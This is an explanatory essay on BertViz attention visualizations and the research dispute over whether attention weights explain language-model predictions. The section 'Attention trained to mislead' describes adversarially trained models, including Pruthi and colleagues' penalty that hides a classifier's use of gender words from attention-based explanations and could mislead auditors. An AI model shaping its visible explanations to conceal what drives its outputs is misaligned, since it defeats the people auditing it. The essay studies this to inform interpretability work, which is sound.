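# Jesse Vig's attention visualizations and the dispute over whether attention is explanation

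## What does BertViz draw, and what did Vig find with it?

BertViz is an open-source program that draws the attention inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all large language models since. Jesse Vig released it in 2019, when he was a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center. Attention is the step in which the network moves information from one part of a text to another. The user runs a model on a sentence, and BertViz draws lines between the words, thick where attention is strong and faint where it is weak.

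Someone who sees a thick line from one word to another will tend to take the second word as a reason for whatever the model produced next. Researchers have disagreed about whether attention shows why a model answered as it did since the year BertViz came out. That year, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention does not explain a model's predictions, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace's tests had not shown this.

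Much of the argument depends on two terms. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be one without being the other. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still judges explanations by both standards, and also by whether they help users reach their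 goals.

### How a model computes attention weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer then revises these vectors in a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, in which each layer has several attention heads, units that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. GPT-2 small, the model in most of Vig's examples, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. "Head 5-10" means layer 5, head 10, counting both from zero.

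From each token's current vector a head computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and the values hold the information that moves. To work out how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, the head multiplies the query of $i$ and the key of $j$ entry by entry, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. In GPT-2 small $d$ is 64, so the divisor is 8. A function named softmax then turns the scaled scores into weights:

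$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The result $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, a number from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every token that $i$ can attend to, which is the whole input in BERT but only the token itself and the ones before it in GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right.

Suppose a token can attend to three tokens and the scaled scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for the token is then 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The weights always sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token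 matches well. In GPT-2, the weight then often goes to the first token.

The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the token's existing vector. A feed-forward network then revises each token's vector separately. Tokens exchange information only through attention, but the other steps also shape the output.

### The three views

By 2015, researchers were already drawing attention weights as heatmaps, grids shaded by weight, for networks that predate the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues published pictures of the transformer's attention in an appendix to the paper that introduced it. One shows several heads linking the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult". They also mentioned that the design might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable. Llion Jones, one of the coauthors, built a tool in 2017 that overlays the attention patterns of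 several heads in different colors. It worked with the team's translation models, which have an encoder and a decoder. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, adapted Jones's tool to BERT and GPT-2 and added two views of his own.

The head view reuses Jones's visualization. Lines connect each token in the left column to the tokens it attends to in the right column. A line's color identifies the head, and its thickness shows the attention weight. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. Vig tried it on "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". In one GPT-2 head, each word attends to the word before it, while in another, the weights are spread roughly evenly over all the earlier words except the first.

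Going through heads this way is slow. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, which produce 384 patterns for every input. The model view therefore shows all the heads in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell is a thumbnail showing only the coarse shape of the pattern, and clicking it enlarges the pattern until the tokens are legible.

The neuron view lays out the attention calculation for one head and one selected token. From left to right, it shows the query, the keys, their products entry by entry, the dot products, and the weights after softmax. Positive numbers are blue and negative ones orange. Vig says the head view and the model view show *what* patterns the model learns, while the neuron view shows *how* the model forms them. The neuron view needs the queries and keys, which most software does not return. On the *BertViz* page on PyPI, Vig still lists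 only three models that support it: BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

*Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* gives a good example of what the neuron view adds. In BERT's head 0-0, tokens spread their attention about evenly over the words of their own sentence and ignore the other sentence in the input. In the neuron view, two to four entries of the query and key vectors dominate the calculation. Their products are strongly positive when query and key come from the same sentence and strongly negative when they do not. Vig traces this to BERT's input layer, which adds to every token a vector marking its sentence. In head 2-0, which attends to the next word, many entries matter, and they differ from position to position. Vig attributes this to the head having to single out one position among 512, which a few entries could hardly do.

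That explains the mechanism that produces the attention weight, but not how the weight affects the model's output. None of the three views shows the value vectors either, which Vig left for future work. A viewer can see from a thick line that a large share of some value vector enters the mixture, but not what that vector contains.

### The doctor and the nurse

The main example in Vig's paper concerns gender bias in GPT-2 small. Vig gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", began the next sentence with either "She" or "He", and let the model continue with the most probable token at each step. After "She", the model wrote *said, "I'm not sure what you're talking about."* This is a response to a question, so "She" is presumably the nurse. After "He", it wrote *asked her if she ever had a heart attack*, which fits the person who asked the question, so "He" is presumably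 the doctor. English grammar allows either pronoun to refer to either person, but both continuations follow the stereotype that doctors are men and nurses are women.

By inspecting the pictures, Vig also found a head whose lines resemble coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun stands for. In this head, "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) later tested the head by intervening on it, and identifies it as head 5-10.

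In the paper, Vig concludes cautiously that the continuations suggest the model's coreference mechanism "may encode gender bias", and that the picture may help people find the source. In an earlier version, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), he went further, writing that the picture suggests the model is "heavily influenced by its perception of gender associated with words", a sentence he left out of the later version.

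The caution seems right. Vig saw both the model's text and the lines of one head change when the pronoun changed. The lines accurately show the attention weights the model used, but a different pronoun alters the computation in many places at once. With 144 heads to look through, someone searching by eye has a fair chance of finding one that fits the proposed explanation, whether or not that head influenced the text.

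A more innocent example has the same gap. In a 2019 article that TOPBOTS republished, Vig had GPT-2 small complete "The dog on the ship ran", and the model wrote that the dog ran off and the crew found it. With "motor" in place of "dog", it wrote that the motor ran at about 100 miles per hour. In one head, "ran" attends closely to "dog", which Vig says makes sense because the next word depends on who or what is running. The swap is good evidence that the word "dog" matters to the output, and the line between the two words in the visualization is good evidence that one head gives "dog" a large weight. But the example doesn't show that this weight affects the output, because Vig changed the word and not the head.

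The paper's other two use cases are more practical. One is paraphrase detection, in which a model judges whether two texts mean the same. The heads worth inspecting link words across the two texts, and they are easy to spot in the model view because their thumbnails have a cross-hatch shape, as in BERT's head 3-0. The other use case concerns GPT-2's head 1-10, where attention fades with distance. The neuron view shows nearly identical queries for every token but the first, so the pattern hardly depends on the text's content, and a small number of entries account for most of the fading. Vig raised the possibility that a user could edit those entries to give the head a longer reach for a scientific text than for a children's story.

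### From single sentences to a corpus

The findings so far come from a handful of sentences. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) looked for patterns across many more. They sampled 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, searched them all for striking examples, and took measurements on a subset of 10,000. They used the software library spaCy to label parts of speech and grammatical links, and they excluded attention to the first token. The model was again GPT-2 small, released in 2019, whose 117 million parameters make it tiny by 2026 standards. The layer numbers that follow describe only that model.

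Many heads favor particular kinds of words. Head 9-0 directs 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with a mean of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, Vig and Belinkov found a head with more than double the mean share. The five heads that most favor determiners (words like "the") are all in the first four layers, while the five that most favor proper nouns are all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov guess that several deep heads identify names of people and places, which may require more context.

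Vig and Belinkov also ranked the sentences for each head by the largest single attention weight in them. For head 10-10, the top sentences contain acronyms. Partway through "AMSA", the head attends to "Safety" in "Australian Maritime Safety Authority", the word that supplies the next letter. Head 11-2 links a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia". Both patterns would help predict the next token, which GPT-2 was trained to do, and they suggest this is the patterns' likely purpose. But ranking by the largest weight favors the neatest cases, and they report that most heads captured more than one type of pattern.

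The result on grammar takes more care to read. A dependency is a link between two words in the structure of a sentence, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Vig and Belinkov define a head's dependency alignment as the share of its attention that connects words with such a link:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij} \, \mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

Here $\mathrm{dep}(i,j)$ is 1 if the two tokens have a dependency relation and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all the sentences. Alignment is highest in the middle layers, though only in a loose sense of "middle", since the peak is in layers 2 to 4 of a model whose layers run from 0 to 11. This agrees with earlier studies that trained separate classifiers to predict grammar from a model's internal vectors.

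Vig and Belinkov had expected heads that attend by position to align poorly with syntactic dependencies, since such heads ignore what the words are. They identified these heads by measuring variability, which is how far a head's weights depart from its own average pattern across sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two positional heads in layer 0 did align poorly, scoring 0.04 and 0.10. But head 4-11 has the highest alignment in the model, 0.42, and also the lowest variability, 0.004. It attends to the previous token more or less regardless of the sentence. Because 42% of adjacent token pairs in this corpus stand in a dependency, a fixed rule of attending to the previous token scores 0.42 without using any grammar.

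Head 4-11 does not parse, but a viewer could easily conclude from the head view that it does, because on a suitable sentence it would show nouns attending to their articles and verbs to their subjects. Seeing the mistake takes many sentences and a measure like variability. The problem is not confined to this head. The chance that two tokens are linked by a dependency falls from 0.42 for neighbors to 0.07 at a distance of five tokens and 0.02 at ten, and across all heads, alignment with dependencies drops as attention distance grows (correlation −0.73). Alignment peaks in layers 2 to 4, where attention also spans the shortest distances, so part of that peak may come from nearness rather than syntax.

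A positional head can still contribute to the model's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence in which one of two names has occurred twice. Some of the heads involved copy information about a token to the position right after it, and other heads rely on that copy to detect the repeated name.

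## What did Jain and Wallace test, and how did Wiegreffe and Pinter reply?

The models in the 2019 dispute were simpler than the transformers Vig visualized. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. For each word, the network produces a hidden state, a vector that can also hold information about any other word in the text. A single attention layer then gives every hidden state a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. Unlike GPT-2, these models have only one attention distribution per text, directly before the output, so this is a likely place for attention to explain predictions if it does so anywhere.

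For a task with two possible answers, the last step is short enough to write out. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state at word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention weight and $\theta$ the parameters of the output layer:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability of one of the answers, for instance that a film review is positive. Each hidden state has its own score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these scores.

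Most of Jain and Wallace's tasks had two possible answers. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. They also told hockey posts from baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) and business news from world news (AG News), and read hospital discharge notes for signs of diabetes or for the type of anemia. Jain and Wallace also included question answering and natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

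Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention faithfully explains predictions, attention weights should agree with feature importance scores, which measure how much each word affects the output. Different attention weights should also lead to different predictions, since otherwise the alternative weights would explain the same prediction equally well.

### Agreement with feature importance

Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient shows how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in output after deleting the word. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by importance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order. A tau of 1 means identical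 rankings, and 0 means no relation. At 0.4, about 70% of pairs are in the same order.

With the BiLSTM, the mean tau between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on SST, 0.37 on IMDB and only 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups. Tau between attention and leave-one-out scores was slightly lower on the first two. Jain and Wallace then replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so that attention averages representations that contain no information from other words. Tau with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 on the same three datasets. Some of that rise is expected, because in the simple model a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. But agreement with leave-one-out scores also rose, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the low agreement, because the model assigns attention weights to hidden states that may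 draw on the whole text, while a heatmap shows those weights over single words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the many irrelevant words in a long text could lower tau, because their weights are tiny and their order is close to arbitrary. But they argued that this noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and on every dataset but one those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out. Attention may still pick out the top few words correctly. Jain and Wallace also granted that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

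Wiegreffe and Pinter at first objected to this experiment in a blog post, arguing that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that baselines were missing. Jain replied with a post of his own. Later, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) called the correlation experiments convincing and directed their criticism elsewhere. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) retraced the blog exchange.

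Serrano and Smith (2019) found similar evidence in a separate study, *Is Attention Interpretable?* They set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent models that attend over the sentences of a document, typically ten or fewer, zeroing the largest weight left the decision unchanged in about 86% to 91% of documents. They then zeroed weights one after another until the decision flipped, ranking them either by attention or by gradient. In all 16 models whose encoders mix neighboring words or sentences, the gradient ranking was faster in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking. In models without such an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

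In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted the words themselves. Removing the word with the most attention changed 5.4% or 8.4% of predictions, depending on the attention formula. Removing the word with the highest value of attention multiplied by its gradient changed 8.2% or 11.7%.

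### Swapping the attention weights

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was small in many texts, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. A heatmap seems to offer a clear explanation for texts like these.

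They then searched for adversarial attention distributions, which differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative $\tilde{\alpha}$ and a two-answer task, the search amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they put weight on none of the same words. For question answering, Jain and Wallace raised the allowed change in the output to 0.05. They often found alternative attention distributions close to the maximum divergence.

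Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review that includes the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention is concentrated on "waste". In the adversarial version, the attention is on "was" instead, but the prediction is still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. For this review, tau between attention and gradients is 0.29, and shuffling the attention weights changes the output by a median of 0.006.

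That last number helps explain the example. If weights in random places nearly always give the same answer, the scores $s_t$ must be strongly negative at most positions. The BiLSTM has already spread the information behind that answer across the hidden states, so it matters little which positions get the most attention weight. The swap therefore suggests that the hidden state at "was" contains a good deal of information about the rest of the text, rather than that the model treats the word itself as negative.

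Patients with diabetes were the main exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found no very different alternatives. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the notes indicate the diagnosis, and the prediction drops if the model doesn't attend to them. For notes without the diagnosis, the weights were as easy to swap as elsewhere.

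Jain and Wallace list several limits to their results. They tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly in recurrent networks, and did not cover tasks such as translation. The adversarial weights might be very unlikely under the trained attention layer. A prediction may also have more than one valid explanation.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter built their reply on the last two of these limits. They first argue that an attention distribution "is not a primitive", because the model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation without providing the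 only one. They add that alternatives are bound to exist in a two-answer task. The model reduces an average IMDB review of 179 words to one number, which many different sets of weights can reproduce.

The strength of the first argument depends on the question being asked. Setting the weights by hand is a reasonable way to test whether they affect the output, and in many of these texts they hardly did. But it cannot show that the model might have produced a different heatmap for the same prediction. Showing that requires training a model that produces one.

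Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the two-answer datasets. They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by retraining them with equal weights on every word. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell slightly on AG News (from 0.964 to 0.960) and 20 Newsgroups (from 0.942 to 0.934), and more on diabetes (from 0.775 to 0.706). They concluded that the two news datasets cannot settle the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both. This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's case, because their lowest correlations came from 20 Newsgroups.

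Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention normally varies by training the same model from eight random starting points. On SST, the attention distributions stayed much the same. For notes without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied widely, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search can change them there.

For the third test, they took attention weights from one model and used them in another that processes each word without its neighbors. The weights determine how much each word counts. The table gives the second model's F1 scores, and the adversarial weights in it come from the models in the fourth test.

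| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the ordinary BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDb, it performed worse with adversarial weights than with equal weights. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the dataset's many positive cases and to a few telltale words that an adversary can hardly avoid.

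This is good evidence that learned attention isn't arbitrary and marks words that bear on the right answer. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a word can be a useful clue for a second model even if the first model didn't rely on it. The adversarial BiLSTM for IMDb illustrates the difference, since it classified reviews about as well as the ordinary one with attention weights that were useless as a guide.

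### Attention trained to mislead

The fourth test supplies what Wiegreffe and Pinter found missing in Jain and Wallace's search. They trained whole models to imitate the ordinary model's predictions while moving their attention away from the ordinary model's. For each text, the training minimizes

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversarial model and $b$ the ordinary one. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pushes the attention away. One set of parameters now has to work for every text, which is much harder than finding new weights for one text at a time.

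Adversarial training still worked on IMDb, where one model reached an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the ordinary model, with an average divergence of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. A model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained only to match the predictions, with $\lambda$ at zero, diverged by just 0.043. Attention was harder to manipulate on the Diabetes dataset, where F1 held at 0.775 up to a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646, below the score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they say Jain and Wallace's method makes it look considerably easier than it is.

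Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, raised a more practical worry, that a company could train a model to hide what it relies on. They too objected that nobody would rely on Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights as explanations, since no model produces them. In their main experiment, a model reads a short biography and predicts whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed some of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons so that gender would help predict the answer. During training they added the penalty $-\lambda \log(1 - m)$, where $m$ is the total attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.". The BiLSTM's attention to these words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while its accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without access to the gender words, accuracy was 93.3%, so the model was still using them. The penalty also worked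 on BERT.

Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each model, with the attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalized model's. They also rated, from 1 to 4, whether the highlights captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary model scored 3.00 and the penalized model 2.67. A model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the influence of gender, but it scored only 1.00 because its attention fell mostly on a single uninformative word. The students agreed almost perfectly, though three people are a small sample.

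Pruthi and colleagues also investigated how the penalized models stayed accurate. In a related task, where pronouns alone determine the answer, they set a penalized BiLSTM's remaining attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. It still got over 99% of cases right, because its hidden states had carried the information to neighboring words. A model that cannot mix words before the attention layer fell to about 50%, which is chance. The penalty did sometimes reduce accuracy. When the task was to judge a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, penalizing attention to the review cut the BiLSTM's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%.

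This means that an auditor who sees no attention on gender words cannot infer that the model ignores gender, at least without knowing how the developer trained it. It does not show that attention misleads in a model trained in the usual way.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

The two sides differed most over whether a second explanation discredits the first. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, that depends on the kind of explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one does not discredit it, and the way to test it is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a sensible requirement, because when a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, the weights do not show how it got from input to output. Jain and Wallace had conceded that several explanations might be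 valid, but thought the model should then highlight all of them. In his blog reply, Jain asked whether attention shows which of the valid causes the model used.

A prediction can stay the same when attention changes for two different reasons. One is that the text may contain the same evidence several times. Serrano and Smith mention questions about sport in which any one of several sentences would reveal the topic. A heatmap that highlights only one of them is incomplete, but it still shows a real reason for the prediction. The other is that a word's hidden state can carry evidence from other words. This is probably true of "was" in the film review, so a heatmap that highlights "was" would identify the wrong word. Deleting words from the text can distinguish these cases, but swapping attention weights cannot, because it leaves the hidden states unchanged.

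The two sides agree about this mixing of words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a later summary for general readers, Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". A high attention weight on that vector would not mean that "movie" alone was important.

Jain and Wallace showed that in many BiLSTM classifiers, attention matches other measures of importance poorly and the prediction barely depends on the exact weights. These findings rule out reading a heatmap as the reason for a prediction without further checks. But the diabetes cases and the better results with simple encoders make their title, "Attention is not Explanation", too sweeping. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the result varies with the dataset and that learned attention carries information about the task. But their trained adversaries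 also gave stronger evidence than Jain and Wallace had that different attention weights can produce similar predictions.

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that no single answer covers every model and dataset. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. The two sides had also written a paper together in 2020 on a design that avoids the problem. One model uses attention to select a few words, and a second model classifies the text from those words alone.

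## How far does the dispute apply to Vig's pictures of transformers?

Vig knew of the criticism by April 2019. In his BertViz paper that month, he wrote that attention "can help interpret a model's decisions" and cited Jain and Wallace only in the conclusion, where he planned to measure how attention affects predictions across a range of tasks. In the more guarded June version, he wrote that attention can help interpret "a model", dropping the mention of decisions, and added that "its value in explaining individual predictions may be limited". That same month, Vig and Belinkov wrote that recent work "casts doubt" on using attention to explain individual predictions. They still saw a place for it beside probing, which trains a separate classifier to find out what a model's vectors encode, because looking at attention is simpler and yields descriptions people can understand.

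A year later Vig was at Salesforce Research, studying transformers trained on protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) call their analyses "purely associative". They cite Jain and Wallace as well as Wiegreffe and Pinter, and say they are not trying to explain predictions or to show that attention causes the model's behavior.

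In BertViz's documentation on GitHub, under the heading *Attention as "explanation"?*, Vig warns that visualizing attention does not necessarily explain predictions directly, again citing both sides. He refers users who want to know how the input influences the output to saliency methods, which compute feature importance scores. He links to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), in which Bastings and Filippova found that people who use attention as explanation often don't state their goal. Usually the goal is to find the input tokens most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer. Bastings and Filippova argue that saliency methods serve this goal and this user better.

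BertViz has continued to attract interest despite the warning. It had 7,356 stars on GitHub in April 2025, and Star History's *jessevig/bertviz* page shows about 8,200 on September 20, 2026. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest, not how people interpret the pictures. Later tools also visualize attention, some alongside other information. exBERT, for example, also finds the tokens in an annotated dataset whose internal vectors are closest to that of a selected token.

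### Two claims a picture can support

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested BertViz or a transformer with many layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute has largely concerned encoder models that classify texts, but says that the value of attention weights as evidence about a model's behavior is contested.

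The 2019 results therefore don't carry over to transformers. A Kendall's tau of 0.4 between attention and gradients in a BiLSTM is not an estimate for any head of GPT-2. Wiegreffe and Pinter's more favorable finding, that a second model can make good use of the attention weights a BiLSTM has learned, doesn't carry over either. But the criticism could still apply to transformers, even though nobody tested them in 2019. The attention layer in a BiLSTM classifier comes directly before the output, while the output of a head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small goes through six more layers, any of which may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused.

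Later experiments on transformers have given similar results. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, describe one in which researchers replaced the usual attention weights with weights that stay the same for every input. Performance on six language benchmarks fell by only 8% on average. This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, mention transformers that learned to process nested brackets. The attention pattern of a single layer could be nearly random while the model remained highly accurate.

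Whether the dispute applies to BertViz depends on the claim someone bases on a picture. A user might claim that head 5-10 of GPT-2 tends to link pronouns to nouns. The 2019 dispute doesn't affect this claim, because it is only about what the head attends to. One picture shows the link in one sentence, and a corpus can show whether the pattern holds in general. The criticism applies in full to claims about why the model produced an output, such as the claim that GPT-2 wrote *said, "I'm not sure what you're talking about"* because head 5-10 linked "She" to "nurse".

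The protein study shows how strong the evidence for a claim about a head can be. Vig and colleagues counted how many attention weights above 0.3 linked amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the sequence. Such pairs make up 1.3% of all pairs in the data, but 44.7% of the strong links in one head of their main model. Another head directed 48.2% of its strong attention to binding sites, where the protein attaches to other molecules, though these are only 4.8% of positions. Vig and colleagues compared their results with those from randomly shuffled weights and corrected for having searched many heads. The model's training data contained only sequences, not three-dimensional shapes.

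Vig and colleagues suggest that attention to neighbors in the folded protein helps the model fill in missing amino acids, which was its training task. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Hunklinger and Ferruz found that researchers studying protein models often conclude from a pattern in the attention weights that the model has captured a biological property. They point out that even when this is right, the model may not use the information when it generates a protein.

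### What the thickness of a line leaves out

A line in BertViz shows how much of a value vector a head takes, but not how large that vector is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \, f(x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is its value vector after the head's last matrix multiplication. They measure what token $j$ contributes by the length of the whole product, $\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and the vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The contributions are then 0.09 and 0.5. BertViz would draw a thick line to the first token, while the second contributed more than five times as much.

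Real vectors seldom differ that much in length. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that lengths within a head typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the head's average. Even in the head where they vary most, the longest vector is about 13 times as long as the shortest, compared with 50 times in the example above. So for most pairs of ordinary words, a much thicker line probably means a larger contribution.

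The exceptions are systematic, though. In BERT's input, a separator token, written [SEP], marks the end of each passage. Many heads give it very large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the heads' vectors for [SEP] tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (rank correlation −0.69), so the token contributes little. The large weights might therefore mislead a reader into thinking that BERT relies on sentence boundaries. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for all other tokens. They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, while the attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency. A picture of the weights therefore cannot show that BERT reduces the influence of words like "the" in this way.

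In a German-to-English translation system, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words to their translations more accurately with the lengths of the weighted vectors than with the weights alone. Someone could draw these lengths instead of the weights, but they still describe only what enters a head's output. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use the result.

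### What a token's vector contains

BertViz labels both ends of each line with a token. In layer 0 the label is accurate, since each vector still represents its own token and position. In later layers, each vector also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each input token contributes to each internal vector. They found heavy mixing that increases from layer to layer, although a vector keeps part of its original token's identity.

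Jain and Wallace suspected the same difficulty in their BiLSTMs. A line in a transformer's first layers clearly leads to a particular word, but many steps remain before the output. Few steps remain by the last layers, but a line to "nurse" may then carry information about "doctor" or "asked".

Brunner and colleagues also proved that if a text has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries, infinitely many attention distributions give the same output. The head computes a weighted sum of one value vector per token. With more vectors than entries, some vectors are combinations of others, so weight can move between them without changing the sum. This result, which looks like a mathematical version of Jain and Wallace's swapped weights, has little bearing on the pictures in Vig's papers. GPT-2's heads use vectors with 64 entries, while the sentence about the doctor and the nurse has about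 ten tokens and the Wikipedia sentences that Vig and Belinkov studied average 27.7. For longer inputs, Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output.

### Null attention and attention sinks

In April 2019, Vig noticed in the model view that many of GPT-2's heads put all their attention on the first token. He called this a "null pattern" and guessed that it occurs when the text doesn't contain the feature the head detects. Vig and Belinkov then measured it and named it null attention. On average, 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token, and in some heads over 97% did. Heads in the first layers put little attention there, so the share in many deeper heads is well above the average. Vig and Belinkov connected this to other studies of the time, which had found that individual heads may have little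 impact on a model's performance.

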